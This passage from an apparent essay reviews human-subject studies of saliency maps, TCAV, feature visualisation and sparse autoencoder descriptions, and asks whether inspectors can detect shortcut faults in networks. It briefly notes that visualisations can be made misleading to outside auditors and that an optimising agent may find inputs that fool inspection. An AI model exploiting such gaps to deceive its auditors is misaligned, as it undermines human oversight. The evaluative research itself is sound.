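Even if a map reflects the network accurately, people still have to draw the right conclusion from it. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested this by asking 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each prediction, participants studied 12 similar photographs with the network's result for each: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half also saw saliency maps for these examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the network's output backwards over the pixels.

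The maps helped slightly. Participants who had them predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, against 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045). But both groups did badly on the photographs that the network got wrong. Overall, they predicted about 47% of its false alarms and 37% of its misses, where guessing would give 50%. (The paper's conclusion gives slightly different figures, also below 50%.) This seems to be mainly because participants were too optimistic about the network. They expected it to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in 42.9%.

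The maps had a much larger effect on which features people mentioned. Participants listed the features they thought the network used. Features that a map can highlight, such as ears and legs, made up 84% of the list for those with maps and 55% for those without. Properties of the whole image, such as contrast and lighting, came up less often. They are hard to mark on a map because they don't belong to particular pixels. A saliency map would therefore have been a poor way to discover that the network in the tank fable was responding to sunshine.

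Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave 320 lay users an image, a classifier's label for it and the classifier's confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some users also saw a heatmap from GradCAM or from Extremal Perturbation, a method that searches for the set of pixels that best supports the label. For comparison, others saw the three most similar training images with that label, or a heatmap from a separate program that marks whatever object stands out, without using the classifier. The test images were of three kinds: unaltered images that the classifier labelled correctly, unaltered images that it mislabelled, and images altered to fool it.

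| Shown in addition to the label and confidence | Everyday images (ImageNet) | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On everyday images, the differences among the heatmaps were not statistically significant. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation or the similar images than with the confidence score alone.

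The results look better for heatmaps if the altered images are left out and the rest are weighted by how often each kind occurs. On everyday images, a rule that accepted or rejected labels using only the classifier's confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence score were right 84.8% of the time, and people with heatmaps up to 88.8%. But the heatmap that didn't depend on the classifier gave a similar benefit, so much of the gain may have come from drawing attention to the main object. The gain is therefore weak evidence that people learned how the classifier worked. On ordinary dog photographs, people with heatmaps did worse than the confidence rule, while people who saw similar training images did slightly better than it.

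*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) ran 19 experiments with 50 people in each. Many of the experiments used bird species, with the names hidden so that participants had to rely on the explanation. With GradCAM, participants believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. A gate that rejected whatever people disbelieved would therefore reject about 33% of the incorrect predictions (its hit rate) and about 28% of the correct ones (its false-alarm rate), which is hardly better than rejecting predictions at random.

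In a harder task, Kim and colleagues showed participants four predictions for the same bird, each with its own heatmap, and asked which was correct. Participants using GradCAM chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the network's top choice was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The maps for correct predictions may simply look more coherent. Whatever the reason, the maps gave people little help when the network was wrong, which is when an inspector most needs it.

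*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested whether clearer maps would fix this, using an artificial "oracle" map designed to give the answer away. Participants with some experience of machine learning compared two models meant to detect trains and buses, one of which had learned from mislabelled pictures of cars, vans and trucks. For each new image, they had to say which model was more likely to be right. In a second task, they predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's answer.

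| Maps shown | Choosing the model | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, while learning only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, throughout | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| GradCAM, throughout | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, throughout | 75.6% | 68.1% |

No condition differed significantly from "None" after correction for multiple comparisons. But the researchers divided only 43 people among seven groups, so this is weak evidence that maps have no effect. If we roughly combine the margins of error, the oracle's effect on choosing a model could be anywhere from a loss of about 5 percentage points to a gain of about 21, so the study can't rule out a benefit that most developers would want.

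Participants' written descriptions suggest that the maps may have both helped and hindered understanding. One model tended to flag cars, which 42% of participants with oracle maps mentioned, compared with 17% of those without maps. In the blurring task, 83% of those without maps noticed the simple rule that if the model had found no train or bus, blurring the image did not change its answer. Only 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or GradCAM maps mentioned this rule. Some of the others proposed elaborate theories about viewing angles and streaks of colour instead.

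More recent evidence is inconclusive. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts who could already see and correct a model's named concepts reached 75% accuracy, and those who also had saliency maps reached 81.7%. The sample was too small for this difference to be statistically significant (p = 0.09). Most of the people in the earlier studies were not experts, and the GradCAM experiments in *HIVE* took about seven minutes each. A trained inspector with a week might do better, but none of these studies tested one.

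### Feeling that one understands

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, then to write out how each one worked. When people rated their understanding again, the ratings fell. The psychologists called this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand a mechanism in more detail than they do until they try to explain it. The illusion was most robust for devices with visible mechanisms, where people may mistake seeing the parts for knowing how they work. A saliency map could have the same effect, because it makes something inside the network visible but the viewer still has to explain it.

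In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for this illusion in explainable AI. They gave people without technical training explanations of single predictions, as lists of how much each factor had contributed rather than as heatmaps. Participants became less sure that they understood the model when the researchers examined their understanding.

Kim and colleagues found something similar in *HIVE*. Participants rated their understanding of the method at 3.7 after hearing it described and 3.8 after completing the task, on a scale where 3 meant "fair" and 4 "good". After they saw their scores, the average rating fell to 3.5. Several said they had expected to do better, and nobody said they had expected to do worse. The drop is small, but it came only after the researchers had marked the answers, and an inspector at a real gate usually has no correct answers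 to check against.

The same participants would choose a model without explanations only if it was more accurate, by 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 points for high-risk ones. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with over 1,500 people, in which explanations made participants more likely to accept an AI's decisions even when the decisions were wrong. In Alqaraawi and colleagues' study, however, participants with maps were no more confident in their predictions than those without.

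Asking inspectors whether they understand a concept is therefore a poor substitute for asking them to predict what the network will do on new cases. Some current research still relies on self-reports. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate whether maps gave enough information to understand a decision and whether they inspired trust in it. Such ratings can show which maps people prefer, but a participant who completely misunderstood the model could still give the maps top ratings.

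Other recent studies used tasks with right and wrong answers. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 people saw an image with one concept highlighted and tried to pick the matching concept from five candidates. They could choose up to three or decline to answer. They also said which candidates they recognised and described each of those in a word or two. This is close to an inspector's first task, identifying the concept. It does not show whether someone who identifies "beak" can predict when the network will mistake something else for one.

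## A blinded test: can people find a shortcut they were not told about?

Most of the saliency studies asked people about a network's individual predictions, but an inspection gate requires a judgement of the network as a whole. The hardest faults to catch are those that leave the network's answers on familiar inputs correct. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) created such a fault by training a network to tell birds from dogs on photographs in which they had put every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. When they tested it on skies and bamboo with no animals, it classified 97% of the pictures by background. It had learned a spurious signal, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task.

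The saliency maps did reflect the fault. Maps from all 15 methods closely resembled the map the background alone would produce, with similarity scores between 0.78 and 0.98, where 1 means identical.

The researchers then asked 54 people, most with some machine learning experience, to act as quality testers for a company that sold image classifiers. They tested a different network, which identified ten dog breeds. In the faulty version, each breed had its own background, with pugs always on a highway and Great Pyrenees always in snow. Participants saw the network's predictions and saliency maps and rated whether they would recommend it for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

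With plain gradients and with SmoothGrad, the median rating was 2 for the faulty network and 4 for a sound one. With Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the gradients along a path from a black image to the real one, both medians were 3, and the faulty network had a slightly higher average rating (3.05 against 2.81). Most participants said that the faulty network's maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it.

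The same people firmly rejected a network trained on wrong labels, but mostly because its predictions were wrong. A network with a shortcut gives the right answer as long as the shortcut is present, so people can't detect the problem from its predictions.

### Planting a tag, a stripe and a blur

In 2022 Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations help an inspector who does not know which fault to look for. The three tasks were judging a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand, grading arthritis in X-rays of the knee, and naming dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background in the training images of a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag "MGH" marked children who had not reached puberty.

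A network may ignore a planted signal, so the researchers first measured how far it relied on the signal. They took images without the signal that the network did not assign to the marked class j, added the signal, and counted how many switched to j:

spurious score = P( f(x with signal) = j, given f(x) ≠ j ).

If adding the tag to 100 X-rays of older children made the network classify 90 of them as "pre-puberty", the score would be 0.9. The researchers called a network faulty if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and sound if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

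They then compared explanations from faulty and sound networks in three ways:

- **Known signal.** How closely does the faulty network's explanation of an image with the signal match an ideal one that marks only the signal? A high score means that the method exposes the fault to someone who looks at the right image.
- **Unknown signal.** On images without the signal, how similar are the explanations from the faulty and the sound network? A high score means that an inspector with only ordinary images is unlikely to notice anything.
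- **False alarm.** On images with the signal, how similar are the explanations from the two networks? A high score means that a sound network can look faulty. A variant compares the sound network's explanation with the ideal explanation for a faulty one.

For saliency maps, they used a standard measure of visual similarity and treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are some of the results for hand X-rays:

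| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: unknown signal | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag: false alarm, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur: known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The maps marked the tag whether or not the network relied on it. When the network did rely on it, Guided Backpropagation had the highest score, although it had failed the earlier randomisation tests. With plain gradients, the faulty network's maps scored 0.65 against the ideal and the sound network's maps scored 0.56. On dog photographs, the sound network's maps scored higher, at 0.76 compared with 0.71 for the faulty network's. A highlighted tag therefore gives an inspector little evidence that the network uses it.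 The blur hardly showed in the maps, even to someone who suspected it.

The scores for unknown signals are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal an unsuspected tag. Guided Backpropagation's similarity score of 0.75 fits this conclusion, but the other three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the researchers' own scale, so their maps did differ between the two networks. However, an inspector vetting a network usually has no sound version to compare it with. The difference therefore helps only if the faulty network's map looks wrong by itself, which this measure does not test.

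The study also covered influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affects the network's error on a given test image. If the inspector picks a test X-ray with a tag, many of the top-ranked training images also have tags, which is a strong hint. But the inspector has to pick a tagged X-ray and then notice the tags. A common check on these rankings is the share of top images in the same class as the test image. That share went up in faulty networks, so the check could make an inspector more confident in a faulty network.

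### How TCAV works, and why somebody has to name the concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV to measure a network's sensitivity to a concept that the user chooses. To find out whether stripes matter to "zebra", the user collects pictures of striped things (30 pictures of a concept were sometimes enough) and some random pictures. A linear probe trained to separate the two sets gives a direction v that points towards "striped". For each zebra picture, TCAV then computes

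S = ∇h(z) · v,

where z is the network's activity at the chosen layer and h(z) is its score for "zebra". S is positive if a small step towards "striped" would raise that score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive.

In an invented example with two units, the gradient for one picture is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), so S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. If S is positive for 80 of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.8. The score doesn't depend on the size of S, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every picture gets the maximum score of 1.

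Any collection of pictures, even a randomly chosen one, yields some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore train the probe repeatedly, typically 500 times, against different random pictures, and discard the concept unless its scores consistently differ from 0.5.

The researchers also tested TCAV on networks whose reliance on captions they could measure. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, made the captions more reliable for some networks than for others, and measured how well each network did on pictures without captions. For cabs and cucumbers, the TCAV scores for "image" and "caption" closely tracked how much the networks had relied on each. When 50 people tried to judge this from saliency maps, they picked the more important of the two 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were "very confident" about as often when they were wrong as when they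 were right. This is good evidence that people can use TCAV to check a shortcut they already suspect, but not that they can use it to find one they don't, because the researchers tested "caption" knowing they had added captions.

In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues tested TCAV on hand X-rays, using both the planted signals and the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, such as the wrist. TCAV revealed the faulty network's reliance on the tag or the stripe when they tested for that signal directly, but it missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they looked only at the anatomical concepts, they found no significant difference between the scores of faulty and sound networks. This does not prove that the scores were the same, but there is reason to expect anatomical scores to reveal little about a shortcut. TCAV scores each concept separately, so a network can respond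 normally to wrists and still rely on a tag that nobody tested. An automatic method that cuts images into segments and treats these as candidate concepts isolated the tag in only a quarter of the images tried.

Inspectors who already suspect the tag can also test for it without TCAV, by pasting it onto some X-rays and counting how many answers change. The spurious score works this way. TCAV is more useful when the suspected feature is easy to illustrate but hard to add to an image, such as gender.

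### Warned and unwarned inspectors

For their blinded study, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people, of whom 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners and 52 had no familiarity with the subject. Participants judged networks that named dog breeds. The researchers explicitly told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and left the other group blinded. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, as a control, only the network's predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the network for deployment, again from 1 to 5. The medians were as follows:

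| Explanation | Sound network, blinded | Sound network, warned | Faulty network, blinded | Faulty network, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No blinded group conclusively rejected the faulty network. Among the warned groups only the one with TCAV did, with a median of 2. (The 2020 study had treated medians of 2 as a sign of uncertainty, so the line between doubt and rejection is itself a little uncertain.)

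The explanations slightly lowered blinded participants' ratings of the faulty network. Its median rating was 4 among those who saw only predictions and 3 among those who saw any of the explanations. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the faulty network's median was also a point below the sound network's. Judged by those medians, a gate that required a rating of at least 4 would have approved the sound network and rejected the faulty one. But a median doesn't show how many individuals would have approved the faulty network, which matters because a real gate may have only one or two inspectors.

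Warning people may have made them more suspicious without making them better at telling the networks apart. The sound network's median rating fell from 4 to 3 in two of the four conditions, TCAV and predictions only, and stayed the same in the others. The warning did not widen the gap between the sound and faulty networks in any condition. With TCAV, for example, the gap was one point both without the warning (4 against 3) and with it (3 against 2). Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, so they could hide a real improvement. Still, the study's one clear rejection may be due as much to general caution as to TCAV.

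Comparing known with unknown faults matters because a gate exists largely to catch faults that nobody has listed. In an invented example, inspectors catch 90% of the faults on their list and 20% of the others. If half of all faults are on the list, the gate catches 55%. But developers can test for listed faults and repair them before anybody inspects the concept. If nine in ten of the faults that reach the gate are then unlisted, it catches only 27%. A trial in which the inspectors know what the researchers planted would produce the 90% figure and greatly overstate how well the gate works.

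### Other tests, and a partly contrary result

The 2022 study covers image networks and explanation methods from 2017 or earlier, and only about a quarter of its participants worked in machine learning. Its rating scale may also have undercounted successes, because a participant who spotted the shortcut but did not mind it would count as having missed it. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues found that people called a network fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased.

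*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by asking people to predict a network's answers. The network was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the background. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the network's answers, and some participants also saw saliency maps. They all then predicted the network's answers for seven new pictures without maps. By the last round, people who had learned without maps were right 62.9% of the time, those with SmoothGrad maps 78.0% and those with GradCAM maps 84.1%. A heatmap that did not depend on the network gave no benefit (61.4%), so the gain did not come merely from having something extra to look at.

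This is the best evidence here that maps can help people work out a shortcut for themselves, but the conditions were favourable. The background was easy to tell from the animal, and the researchers made sure that half of the network's answers were wrong. A network that had passed its accuracy tests would rarely get so many ordinary test pictures wrong. When Colin and colleagues used a network that confused kit foxes with red foxes, none of the maps helped. They suggest that maps are of little use when the parts they highlight look similar in both animals.

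Sixt and colleagues gave participants a list of five attributes and asked which ones a network used to classify cartoon-like animals built from blocks. The network relied mostly on leg position, but also on colour and, less strongly, on block shape. Participants who saw automatically discovered concepts, shown as highlighted regions, were right about 32% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Those who saw only a grid of images sorted by the network's output scored 81%. A third group saw counterfactuals, which are images altered step by step to change the network's answer. They scored 85%, which was not significantly better than the grid group.

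The counterfactuals did help with the less obvious shortcut, and 82% of the people who had them recognised that colour mattered, against 59% with the grid. Some people missed it because they expected a rule without exceptions. One participant dismissed colour because both kinds of animal included blue ones, even though blue was more common in one kind. The counterfactuals also changed the background very slightly, which misled some people into thinking the network used it. The study gave participants a list of attributes, so the results probably overstate how well people would do if they had to think of colour themselves.

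The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial in which medical training did not make up for the lack of a warning about bias. The 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure and were right about 73% of the time without AI. When the researchers showed them predictions from deliberately biased models, one of which tended to predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. Some clinicians also saw heatmaps that highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, but according to Healthcare Dive this recovered only 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Nearly 67% of the participants did not know that models could be systematically biased. The comparison with a gate is loose, because the clinicians were treating patients on paper rather than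 vetting a model.

More recent work covers other kinds of model and display. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), which tested visualisations of biased models on 818 non-experts, reports that better comprehension went with lower trust. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) gave 83 people a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the American bar exam and everyone else would pass. All participants saw candidates' profiles and the model's predictions. Some also saw accurate but unhelpful information, such as the model's overall accuracy, charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates.

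People who saw all of this agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. In the group given the least information, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the groups given more. The researchers had chosen details that would not expose the fault, so the experiment does not show that a well-chosen explanation would fail. Still, none of the 83 participants fully identified the fault, which was a two-part rule based on facts printed in every profile.

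## Judging a network's learned units from pictures and examples

The inspectors in the shortcut studies judged whole networks. Vetting a single concept is a narrower job, since the inspector only has to work out what one unit inside the network responds to. In an image network, a unit is often a channel, which detects the same learned pattern at every position in the image. Its activation is its average response across all positions. Inspectors usually study images that activate the unit strongly, which they either synthesise or find in a dataset.

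To synthesise one by feature visualisation, a program starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the image x in the direction that most increases the unit's activation a:

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x,

where η sets the size of each step. Without further constraints, the result tends to look like noise. A widely used method, which Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2017, therefore shifts and rotates the image slightly as it goes, so that only patterns that survive such changes build up. If the inspector wants several images, an extra term favours ones that differ from each other. These constraints make the pictures easier to read, but harder to attribute to the network alone.

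Finding top examples is simpler. A program runs every image in a dataset through the network and keeps the ones that activate the unit most.

### Which image activates the unit more?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could predict which images activate a unit. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated the unit and nine from the opposite end of its range. They then saw two new photographs, one from each end, and chose the one they thought activated the unit more. Guessing would be right half the time.

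The first experiment used 45 units from GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, and ten people who knew such networks. They were right 92% of the time when the reference images were photographs and 82% when they were synthetic. Without reference images, they did little better than guessing. A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 other units, found no significant difference between experts and lay people. The number of reference images mattered more than expertise. With only the top image, accuracy was 73% for photographs and about 65% for synthetic images. With the nine images that activated the unit most and the nine that activated it least, accuracy was 91% for photographs and 72% for synthetic images.

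These are good scores, but a participant can get the answer right without knowing what the unit detects. If the top photographs for a unit all show dogs on grass, the new photograph of a dog on grass is the obvious choice whether the unit responds to dogs or to grass, but vetting the unit requires knowing which.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could tell which parts of a photograph matter to a unit. They took a photograph that strongly activated the unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different part. In one copy the square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants chose the copy that they thought still activated the unit more. If the photograph showed a dog on grass, for example,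 it helped to know whether the unit responded to the dog or the grass.

Fifty crowd workers took the test without reference images and were right 60% of the time. Groups of 50 with reference images scored 66% to 67%, whether the images were synthetic, natural, mixed or blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. Choosing the copy that left the main object more visible would have scored 63% without any reference images. Two of the researchers scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd. Some units were much easier than others, and a fixed-size square can't isolate a small feature, so the test may understate what people knew. Even so, people who could match images very well got little help from the reference images in predicting what a change to an image would do.

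Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, found that larger networks did not have clearer units, even though they have more units to devote to separate patterns. They repeated the original forced-choice task on nine networks with between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, some trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. Of over 130,000 responses, 76,000 passed the quality checks. Participants scored about 80% with natural photographs. None of the newer networks was easier to read than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs were slightly harder.

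Those scores all come from the easiest version of the task, where the new photographs lie at the two extremes of the unit's range. The researchers also tested two of the networks with photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation and the matching percentile at the low end. Only about one image in a hundred activates a unit more than an image at the 99th percentile, yet accuracy dropped sharply with natural reference images and fell close to chance with synthetic ones. Accuracy dropped further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that were easy to interpret at the extremes were not reliably easy to interpret at less extreme activations.

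Someone who approves a "dog" unit from its top images may therefore know its strongest cases well but have little idea where it stops responding. Checking the whole range would also be expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that even the basic task would cost about $25,000 for the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet, a small network by current standards.

### Synthetic images and ordinary ones

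The poor results for synthetic images may be due to how the network processes them. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) reasoned that if a visualisation shows how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do as it passes through the network. They measured this similarity in activation for visualisations of units in GoogLeNet's final layer, where each unit stands for a known class. On their scale, 1 means a visualisation is as similar to photographs of its class as those photographs are to each other, and 0 means it is no more similar to them than photographs of other classes are.

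The score stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In many of the low-scoring layers, photographs of cats had no more in common with the "cat" visualisation than photographs of pizzas did. The mismatch might be harmless in the earliest layers, which deal with edges and textures, but it extended to layers that researchers associate with parts of objects. The test covered one method and the final layer of one network, so it doesn't establish how visualisations of hidden units behave.

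A strange visualisation is still useful when vetting a concept before an agent optimises for it. It is a poor guide to how the unit responds to ordinary photographs, but it shows what a search for high activation can find. An agent that can choose its inputs as freely as the visualisation program does might find similar ones.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what the extremes can reveal. Let f(x) be a unit's activation on image x, and suppose that the inspector knows exactly which images produce the highest and lowest activations, f_max and f_min, and what those values are. Guessing the midpoint for every other image gives an error of at most

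(f_max − f_min) / 2.

For neural networks in general, no cleverer use of the two images can guarantee a smaller error. For example, two units could both reach 1 on the same picture of a cat and 0 on the same blank picture, while on nearly everything else one has an activation of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Their visualisations would be identical, so any activation the inspector predicted from them for those other images would be badly wrong for at least one unit. The inspector can't even be sure whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. This is also true for some much simpler functions, although the extremes are enough if f is a straight-line function of a single number.

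The proof concerns guarantees, so it covers the worst case. Real units may be better behaved, and participants in the forced-choice experiments did beat chance. The proof also assumes that the inspector sees only the extremes, which is a reason to show people images from the middle of the range as well. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations misleading while barely changing its behaviour on ordinary images, so the visualisations are weak evidence for an outside auditor.

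### Different themes in different datasets

Natural examples can also mislead, because the theme of a unit's top examples can change from one dataset to the next, as it did for neuron 221 in BERT. Bolukbasi and colleagues called this an "interpretability illusion". Across four datasets, the neurons they examined had an average of 2.5 distinct themes each. The annotators did not know whether they were looking at top sentences or random ones, so they weren't finding themes merely because they expected them.

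The researchers trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. It represents each sentence as a point in a high-dimensional space, with similar sentences close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences furthest in a given direction within one region are often neighbours, so they tend to share a topic whatever the direction represents. A few unusual sentences also recur across neurons' top-ten lists. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in these lists, though the illusion persisted when the researchers left these sentences out. The annotators' imaginations also contributed, since one found almost three times as many patterns per set as another.

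Some directions did have a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. In a single dataset, chance alone would produce a steady trend for 1.7% of word-neuron pairs. The actual share was between 23% and 30% in each dataset, but only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four. Chance would rarely produce a trend in all four datasets, so 1.9% is still far above chance, though far lower than an inspector who saw only one dataset would expect. An inspector should therefore look at top examples from several datasets, including one that resembles the setting in which the agent will act.

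### Testing written descriptions on new text

A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers have one language model describe them and another test the descriptions. The quality of these descriptions matters in practice because developers have begun to use the features to screen training data.

*SAGE* (2025) tests a feature's description in two ways. In the first, a model sees only the description and predicts how strongly the feature will respond to each word of unseen text, including text that activates it weakly. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activation. In the second, a model writes new sentences to fit the description. A sentence succeeds if it activates the feature more than half as strongly as the strongest original example did.

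Existing descriptions do only moderately well. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), the standard descriptions of features in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.3 out of 100 when a model used them to predict activations. *SAEExplainer* (2026) discusses a feature that Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, described as instructions for web development. Text written to fit that description did not activate the feature at all. The feature responded to code in one programming language, Dart. The researchers chose this case to demonstrate their own method, so it does not indicate how common such errors are.

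The choice of test text can also inflate a description's score. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that scores fell significantly when the test used only random fragments instead of a mixture of random fragments and top examples. SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in early layers.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on trained language models and on copies with random weights. To score a feature's description, a judge model read it alongside a passage with certain words marked, and decided whether those words had activated the feature. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores were similar for the trained models and their random copies.

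Even a random network represents each word in a consistent way, so an SAE can find features that respond to one word or a few. "The word 'serendipitous'" may accurately describe such a feature, even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues found that features covered a wider range of words in later layers of the trained models, but not of the random ones. A high score is therefore evidence that the description fits the feature's activity, but not that the network has learned a concept of any depth, so an inspector looking for a feature that tracks harmful intent could easily choose one that responds only to alarming words.

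Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and made part of the SAE random. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction each feature stands for. When the researchers kept the decoder's directions close to their random starting points, descriptions of the features were right about 88% of the time, compared with 90% for a fully trained SAE.

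That baseline was only partly random, because the encoder had still learned when to activate each feature, which is what the descriptions have to predict. The researchers also tried the reverse, with a random encoder that could adjust only its activation thresholds. Only about 30% of its features scored above 70%. So the scores depend on some of what an SAE learns, but they provide little evidence about whether its directions are the right ones.

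The 90% figure also depends on the test, in which half of the passages activated the feature. Most features are rare in ordinary text. If a feature were active in one passage out of 100, and its description gave the right answer for 90% of passages with the feature and 90% of those without, then out of 10,000 passages the description would correctly pick out 90 and wrongly pick out 990. An inspector who relied on it to find the feature would be wrong about 11 of every 12 passages it picked out.

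Learned features might be easier to tell from random ones by their effects on the model's output than by when they are active. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), which introduced the scoring methods that both studies adapted, reports that random features had uninterpretable effects on output. But Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs with nearly random directions scored 0.73 at editing facts, such as the country a model associates with Paris, compared with 0.72 for trained SAEs, so judging features by their effects on output may not be reliable either.

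### Core or spurious: a gate run by crowd workers

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) had people judge learned features on a large scale. They used an image classifier trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its inputs, because such training tends to produce features that people can recognise. For each of 232 kinds of object, they selected the five features that contributed most to the network's score for that object, giving 1,160 object-feature pairs. They measured each feature's contribution by multiplying its average activation by its weight in the score.

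Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw two panels. One showed the feature:

- the five images that activated it most, among those the network had assigned to that kind of object;
- the same images with heatmaps marking where the feature was active;
- versions of the images that a program had altered to increase the feature's activation.

The other panel showed the object's name, broader category and definition, three sample photographs and links to Wikipedia. Workers then said whether the feature focused on part of the main object, on a separate object or on the background, rated their confidence and gave a reason. Five workers judged each feature. Singla and Feizi labelled it "core" if most of them chose the main object and "spurious" if most chose a separate object or the background.

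This question is easier than "What does this unit detect?", but its wording affected workers' answers. In an early trial, the researchers defined a spurious feature as something one could remove without changing what the object was. Workers then marked dogs' limbs as spurious, since a dog without visible limbs is still recognisable. The researchers redefined a spurious feature as anything that was not part of the object.

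The 205 workers labelled 160 features spurious and 1,000 core, and 93 of the 232 kinds of object had at least one spurious feature. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious. At ten cents each, the 5,800 judgements would have cost about $580 before fees and bonuses. At the average pay of $8 an hour, each would have taken around 45 seconds. In their reasons, the workers mentioned the highlighted regions more than 1,200 times and the altered images only 29 times, partly because the instructions told them to use the altered images only if the heatmap was unclear.

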